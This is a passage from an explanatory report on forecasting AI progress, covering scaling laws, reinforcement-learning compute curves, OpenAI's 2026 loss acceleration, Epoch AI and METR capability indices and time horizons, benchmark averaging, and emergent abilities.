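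This formula has only one input, so it is easier to fit than one that separates size from data. The developer needs the best loss at each level of compute. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* notes that the two-input formula needs nearly optimal runs across many combinations of size and data. However, the one-input formula cannot predict the loss if the developer departs from the usual ratio of tokens to weights.

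The engineers also predicted a coding score from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that a program can check automatically. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average log(pass rate) = kC^(−m)

where k and m are positive numbers found by fitting. The logarithm reveals progress long before a model becomes reliable. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts scores 6.9 on this scale and one that solves it once in 100 attempts scores 4.6, although both would usually fail a single attempt. The method needs small models that succeed at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

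The coding forecast was accurate for the group of problems shown in the report and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The engineers recorded these forecasts before training finished, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the result. An accurate forecast over a factor of 1,000 or more in compute is therefore possible when the method stays fixed. However, we can't infer how often such forecasts fail from one case that OpenAI chose to publish.

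### Reinforcement learning

Developers need a separate forecast for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip). They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and measured how often the models solved 1,000 similar problems kept out of the training set. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

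R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate, R₀ its starting value, and A the ceiling it approaches. C is now the compute spent on reinforcement learning. At C_mid, the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, the model has made three quarters of the gain at three times C_mid and nine tenths at nine times C_mid. A and B here are unrelated to the coefficients in the formula for loss.

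In the longest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion weights, and it closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. These extrapolations covered factors of 2 and 2.8 in compute, compared with 1,000 or more for GPT-4's loss.

The recipe also had to be stable. Khatri and colleagues made their first comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours because some variants broke down beyond that. Stable variants had different ceilings. For example, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared only early scores would have chosen a method that was worse at scale.

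Estimating the ceiling from early results is difficult because curves with different ceilings can look alike at first. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the observed runs almost perfectly, but the second has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict success rates above 100%. The levelling-off usually begins only after far more training than most researchers can afford, so they cannot tell from their data where it will happen.

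In that study, extrapolations up to twice the compute were very reliable for mathematics and for the average over tasks. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Developers often increase compute by much more than that. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Nobody has shown publicly that these curves can predict the result of such a large increase.

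### Seven times faster after February 2026

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record as part of a proposal to limit development based on loss. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the test code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and more recent models had gone below 0.8. These figures can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, which was measured on different text.

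Cotra and Denain at METR estimate that the acceleration was about sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give a fourfold to tenfold acceleration, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

If someone in February had extended the old trend to mid-November, their forecast would have been about 0.10 too high by METR's fit. That error is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

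Even if a scaling law correctly predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, a forecast for a given date can miss because it assumes the wrong amount. Suppose a developer's models follow the 2022 Chinchilla coefficients exactly. In January, the developer expects to double its compute by the end of the year and forecasts a loss of 1.91. It instead increases its compute a hundredfold and reaches 1.81, as the formula gives for that amount. The year-end forecast was therefore 0.10 too high.

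OpenAI's models offer a hint that release date alone does not predict loss. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). But GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI evidently reached a lower loss by building a larger model, then returned to models with a higher loss.

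The chart of OpenAI's models shows dates rather than training compute, so nobody outside the company can check whether the models followed a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

If the method stays the same and compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall more slowly each year. In the Chinchilla example, the first tenfold increase lowered it by 0.07 and the second by 0.05. Cotra and Denain likewise observed that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The acceleration therefore needs another explanation.

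Training methods may have improved faster. A method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute has the same effect as tripling the compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that such progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, added that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. This makes better methods a plausible cause at OpenAI too, but does not establish how much they contributed there or why progress would have sped up in February.

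AI systems may be speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, considered a METR investigation of Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She concluded that the company had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the effect of coding agents at the company, using measures such as the number of experiments and lines of code changed. These measure research activity, and more activity need not lower loss proportionally.

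The size of the break is a problem for this explanation. If AI doubled the speed of research at OpenAI as well, the loss might fall about twice as fast, but even the lowest estimate is four times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, partly made by AI, could come as early as 2027. This suggests he does not think it has happened yet, which also counts slightly against the explanation.

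A third possibility is that OpenAI released several years of progress at once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and chip supply kept growing. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The writer suggested that once OpenAI had solved its problems with large runs, it could apply the accumulated improvements and then scale up in several quick steps. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

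gw did not claim to have proved this, but called it the explanation that others should have to beat. It accounts best for the timing and for the long flat stretch beforehand. It also implies that neither slope is a good guide to the future. By METR's fit, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average from late 2022 to late 2026, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. If a backlog caused the break, the fall should slow towards a rate like that average as OpenAI uses it up. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the fast rate should last or increase.

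Part of the break may also come from how OpenAI measured it. The held-out code set is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact, though the blog doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Loss is an average per token, so if the new method uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code equally well gets a loss 11% higher. This could hide an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early slope look too flat. The change in tokenization cannot have caused the steep fall in 2026, which came later.

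The test also consists only of code, so a company can lower its loss on the test by putting more code into its training data, without improving as much on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the ordinary choices that might bring future gains in pretraining.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record on 4 December 2026, which helps to separate causes specific to OpenAI from causes that affect the whole industry. Techkoll reported that METR's researchers then added to their analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies used different test texts, so the sizes of the falls cannot be compared directly.

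The comparison supports the idea of a backlog at OpenAI, since OpenAI had the flatter record and the sharper break. But a backlog at OpenAI would not make Anthropic's loss fall faster, so if the acceleration at Anthropic is real, both companies may also have benefited from something they share, such as faster growth in compute or help from AI. Neither company has published the compute and efficiency figures needed to determine how much each factor contributed.

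### No matching break in capability indices

When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, Epoch AI's capability index and a similar index from METR both continued on their previous trends. If a lower loss makes a model more capable, the faster fall should have shown up in both.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarised. Models differ in how well they predict a single token, which the loss measures, and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. The indices let models write at length before answering, so improving at either can raise a model's score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

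There is good evidence that a model's capabilities can improve without a lower loss. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased the capabilities of Anthropic's models while hardly changing their loss.

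Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, the index rose about half as fast over time as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code or on other text. Ivanov was unsure whether it also holds for the leading companies' closed models.

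These findings explain how the index could rise while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. They do not fully explain why the index failed to speed up once the loss fell quickly. That would require gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to have slowed at about the same time, or the lower loss to matter less for the tasks in the index. The METR researchers call their account only a possible explanation, and their note had less review than METR's full reports. Scoring all the models again without letting them write out any reasoning would test the explanation. If it is right, a break should appear in those scores in early 2026.

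## How far ahead do average benchmark scores follow a trend?

Average scores over many tasks have followed straight lines closely enough to be forecast several months ahead. Longer forecasts have been less accurate. Progress sped up in 2024 on many tasks at once, so forecasts that extended the earlier line would have been too low, by a larger amount each month.

### Smooth totals from sudden parts

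A model's loss can fall smoothly even if it acquires each of its abilities suddenly. Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT described one way this could happen in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They supposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or ability, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some quanta help predict far more tokens than others, and the network learns those first because they reduce the loss most.

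They also assumed that the kth most common quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α). After a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it could still remove depends on the total share of the rest, which is roughly proportional to n^−α.

If α = 1, a network with 10 quanta still lacks what it needs for 5.8% of tokens, compared with 0.6% for a network with 100 quanta and 0.06% for one with 1,000. Learning the 101st quantum suddenly improves the network's predictions, but only for 0.006% of tokens, so the average hardly changes. If larger networks learn more quanta in proportion to their size, the loss follows the same kind of curve as the A/N^α term in the Chinchilla formula. In that formula α was about 0.34, so the real loss falls much more slowly than in this example.

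Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem made of many small puzzles. To solve each one, a network had to determine whether a few particular digits in a string of zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, yet the average loss over all the puzzles fell along a smooth power law. In real language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly as the models grew, while on others it fell gradually. The researchers could only tentatively link the frequencies of quanta in real text to the observed scaling law, so their explanation is much better established for the puzzles than for language.

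### Averaging removes only independent errors

The total is smooth in this model because the jumps are small and come at different times. Like any other average, a benchmark average doesn't smooth out a change that affects most of the tasks together.

Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's scores on n benchmarks. Each prediction has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors on any two benchmarks have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

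σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding benchmarks shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The table gives the standard deviation of the average error when σ is 10 percentage points.

| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

If forecast errors on different benchmarks are independent, averaging a thousand benchmarks makes the typical error about thirty times smaller than for a single score. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, averaging a thousand reduces the error by less than half, and the first ten provide nearly all of that reduction. Errors can be correlated because one change affects many benchmarks at once. For example, a new training method might raise scores in mathematics, coding and science together. An unusually warm ocean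 similarly makes a season's average temperature harder to forecast, because it shifts every day of the season in the same direction.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Scores on a single benchmark rarely follow a trend for long, because models soon approach the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be noise. Extending the earlier years of rapid improvement in a straight line would have predicted scores above 100%.

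Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this ceiling by combining easier and harder benchmarks on one scale. The statistical model behind it assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. This α has nothing to do with the one in the scaling laws. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

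Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Epoch AI does the reverse and estimates capabilities from scores. If another model scores 60% and 27%, the first score implies a capability of 144 and the second implies 150. The value that best fits both is about 146.

The difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so a computer estimates them together with the capabilities, using scores from about 200 models and 50 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

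The uncertainty in each score is large compared with a few months of progress. In a table that Epoch AI compiled around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 (confidence interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 had 152.0 (149.0 to 157.0), so the order of the two was unclear. Old scores also shift when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates them all. OpenAI's o3 had 146.8 in that table and 147.1 in a later one. It was therefore partly luck that the straight line came within 0.2 points of GPT-5.4 Pro's score.

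### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon is measured by how long a task takes a person, so it needs no special scale. METR keeps its estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR produced the version used for most of 2026.

METR wrote 228 software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, each with a program that scores the result. Software engineers attempted each task, typically about four times, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For the 29% of tasks without a valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model then attempted the tasks several times, and the time it took did not matter.

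For each model, METR fitted a curve relating the chance of success p to the human time t in minutes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

A higher a means a more able model, and b sets how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. For example, a model with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6 has a time horizon of 64 minutes. It would succeed on 80% of 13-minute tasks and 15% of eight-hour tasks.

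GPT-4, released in 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. The longest time horizon at that point was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, at 59 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time was 3.6 months.

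These figures allow a rough test of the trend over about 20 months. The table compares three forecasts that someone could have made in early 2025, with a working week counted as 40 hours.

| Forecast made in early 2025 | Predicted time horizon after 20 months | Ratio of actual to predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 41 |
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours | 5.6 |
| Doubling every four months | 31 hours | 1.3 |

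The long-run trend gave a much better forecast than assuming no change, but that forecast was too low by a factor of more than five. The faster trend was nearly right, although in early 2025 it was based on only about a year of data and half a dozen models. METR also changed its tasks during this period, which may explain part of the difference.

Some critics suspected that the statistical method itself produced the exponential growth. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from late 2025, argued that the trend follows almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. A METR employee replied by fitting a different curve, which also gave exponential growth. According to the employee, the growth is exponential because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and the share of them that models complete has risen at a roughly steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian likewise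 treat the growth as a real finding, because the method doesn't use release dates to estimate the time horizons.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public test of how well trends predict capability measures. It covers Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices built for the study. One combines results from several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code, without external tools.

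The researchers compared eight kinds of curve. The simplest was a straight line. A second fitted separate lines to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to all other models. A third allowed at most one bend. The other five curved upwards: a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date.

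They fitted each curve to the results of models released up to some date, predicted the results of everything released in the following six months, and measured the error. Then they added one more observation and repeated the process. They also tested forecasts of the next release alone and of periods of 3, 9 and 12 months, but had chosen in advance to use six months as the main test.

| Measure | Earliest end of the data used for fitting | Best forecasts |
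|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. This result held across four ways of preparing the data, including one designed so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. WeirdML scores showed no such speedup, possibly because companies did not train their models for such restricted conditions. A change of slope would also be hard to detect on WeirdML, because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

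Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so the data do not determine the growth rate. This matters mainly for long forecasts. Suppose that after t years one curve has risen by 15t points and another by 15t + 2t². They differ by half a point after six months, far less than the uncertainty in any single score. After three years they differ by 18 points, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

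The winning curve also depends on hindsight. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so nobody outside the company could have fitted a separate line to such models in June 2024. The tests show that a straight trend predicted well once reasoning models had established it, but not that anyone could have forecast the trend break.

In a separate estimate of the break's size, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose 90% faster after April 2024, and that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. These figures are smaller than "two to three times" because they compare the best models of any kind before and after a date. With a 90% acceleration, extending the old trend would have predicted only about 53% of the later rise. That would still have been more accurate than predicting no change, but the error would have grown every month.

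Progress may have accelerated again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an internal version of Epoch AI's index. As Cotra summarises it, capabilities at Anthropic rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the case.

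Epoch AI's public index stayed on its earlier trend in 2026, even when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Both can be true because one company can speed up while the best score across all companies keeps rising at the same rate. In November 2025, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about four points behind Gemini 3 Pro, so some of Anthropic's faster progress may have been catching up.

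### The best score for a given amount of compute

Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores from compute instead of the date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used results from about 5,000 existing versions of open-weight models and evaluated about 2,000 more themselves.

Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, because developers train them differently afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve for each benchmark to the 98th percentile of scores, rather than the average. Only 2% of models with a given amount of compute score above the 98th percentile, so the curve estimates what a developer could achieve with good methods of the time. The table gives the estimates for 10²⁴ operations, a little less than twice the compute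 used for Chinchilla.

| Benchmark | Content | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To see whether the curves lasted, they divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted each curve to one period and tested it on the next. If a curve still held, 98% of the new models should have scored at or below it. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, more new models than expected beat the curve in the earliest test. The MATH Level 5 curve kept moving upwards, so the same compute produced a higher score each time.

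Training after pretraining explains much of the difference. Models fresh from pretraining already scored close to the attainable limit on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where better training methods had more room to raise scores. Scores straight after pretraining also rose much less consistently with compute than the best scores after further training, and a base model trained with more compute often scored lower than one trained with less.

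These conditional forecasts succeeded, but each test looked only about three months ahead and used only amounts of compute that both periods covered. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect, since by the paper's scoring rule the S-shaped curves had a forecast skill of 0.21 against a baseline that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the attainable scores at any time, and that the old curves would not predict the increase.

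### Few long tasks, with uncertain lengths

Unlike MMLU's scale, the time-horizon scale can keep being extended, but only if METR writes longer tasks and finds out how long people take to do them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, it fails too few to show clearly at what task length its success rate drops to 50%. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, which is equivalent to about 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

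The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the expanded suite, had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates, using one approach, that correcting for errors in task length would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40% but hardly changed those of other models.

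Individual tasks can greatly affect a model's measured time horizon. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but had a time horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks lasting two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity exercises. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and companies were already training their models in cybersecurity and machine learning for commercial reasons. Progress on such a suite may therefore be faster than progress on software work in general.

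The trend in time horizons is much more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Errors in those times as large as the typical difference between one person and another could raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

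If every time horizon is wrong by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by about five months. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope. For example, METR might have recruited stronger engineers for harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary engineer. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

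Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and compared this with how long it takes people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty barely rose with length. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes much more improvement. A forecaster who extrapolated from the pace of the first increase would overestimate later progress. Nguyen and Fithian's revised curves also predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

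### Whether the indices have meaningful units

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability* (4 August 2026). He argues that no measure of AI capability has a good y-axis. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that each extra point on a capability index, or each extra hour of time horizon, is the same amount of improvement. The measures may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another.

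Whether progress is accelerating can depend on whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. METR's time horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes in the expanded suite. The gain of 426 minutes was greater than all previous progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, which is large without being extraordinary. Lewis thinks doublings are closer to most people's impressions, and suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, an exponential rise in time horizon would correspond to steady improvement in ability.

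Epoch AI's index assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve once it is shifted and stretched. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks do. Many of the newer ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models do best. The tasks in METR's suite also change in kind as they get longer, from single actions to projects. Changes in the tests could therefore explain part of the 2024 acceleration, in which case the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Scores on WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not change in this way, did not accelerate.

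It is unclear how much of the acceleration this explains. Nguyen and Fithian's flat region would make progress look faster while models crossed it, but models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and the time horizon kept doubling about every four months. That counts against a brief distortion as the whole explanation, though it doesn't rule out a lasting difference between short and long tasks.

The objection matters less for forecasts of things people can observe. "By next December, a model will complete half of a given set of 100-hour tasks" is true or false whatever the scale. The scale affects which trend line the forecaster extends, and past forecasts can show which scale works better. But even consistently accurate forecasts of an index would not show that a ten-point rise matters as much in practice at 160 as at 130. The essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends following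 particular milestones, comparing samples of models' work side by side, and tracking use and economic effects, even though these are slower and harder to measure.

### Work without a checkable answer

In the full title of its November 2026 report, METR described progress as rapid and increasingly difficult to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were most interested in abilities that could speed up AI research. They added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones in which success depends on judgement.

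Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported much weaker results on the open-ended tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI had warned in April that the acceleration it found might not extend beyond such work.

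*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests a large gap between time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index and the figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research tasks. The index implied that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the index would have predicted.

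The comparison is rough because the two kinds of task differ. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a known solution, while some of a company's research tasks may be impossible, which would lower the measured time horizon however good the model was. But impossible tasks alone would not explain slower growth unless they became more common. A trend measured on tasks with checkable answers can therefore continue as predicted while the same models improve at a different rate in the work the forecast was meant to inform.

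## Can the arrival of a specific ability be forecast?

Forecasts of when models will acquire a specific ability have been much less reliable than forecasts of loss or of average benchmark scores. Small models often score zero on the task, so there is no trend to extend, and two training runs of the same size can differ in whether the model acquires the ability. In 2026 researchers got better results by measuring how much help small models need to succeed. One of their forecasts came within 3 percentage points of the actual result across a thousandfold increase in compute, but it required an existing test with worked solutions.

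### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a chart of score against training compute, the score stays close to guessing up to some amount of compute and then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of examples, including these:

| Ability | First model in its family to show it | Training compute (operations) |
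|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion weights | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Doing better on maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows how a forecast based on a flat line can fail. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on this test. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then passed the test without such a change, using several times as much compute as Chinchilla.

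These thresholds also depend on the training method. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and it helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. So a threshold measured in one family of models may not hold in another.

### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

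In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has a chance p of getting each token right, and an answer counts only if all n of its tokens are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, which is only roughly true, then

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

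| Chance of getting each token right | Accuracy, 5-token answers | Accuracy, 30-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 98% | 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 90% barely improves on 30-token answers, and still gets only 4% of them fully right. A further rise to 98% brings that score to 55%. A small test can hide the early progress. At 80% per token, the model gets about one answer in 800 fully right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 200 questions.

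Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

The researchers also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives full credit if the model's most probable choice is correct and none otherwise. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump under the second rule, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the models' probabilities with the Brier score instead. They could also create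 apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This explains why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's coding score from the logarithm of the pass rate.

### What smoother scoring leaves unexplained

A smooth measure of progress, such as accuracy per token, is not enough to predict when a model will become useful. Someone who wants a working program needs every token to be right, so accuracy on whole answers, which rises more steeply, matters more to them. A small error in the per-token forecast also becomes a larger error in the whole-answer forecast. If a forecaster expects 97% accuracy per token and the model reaches 98%, the predicted share of fully correct 30-token answers is 40% and the actual share is 55%.

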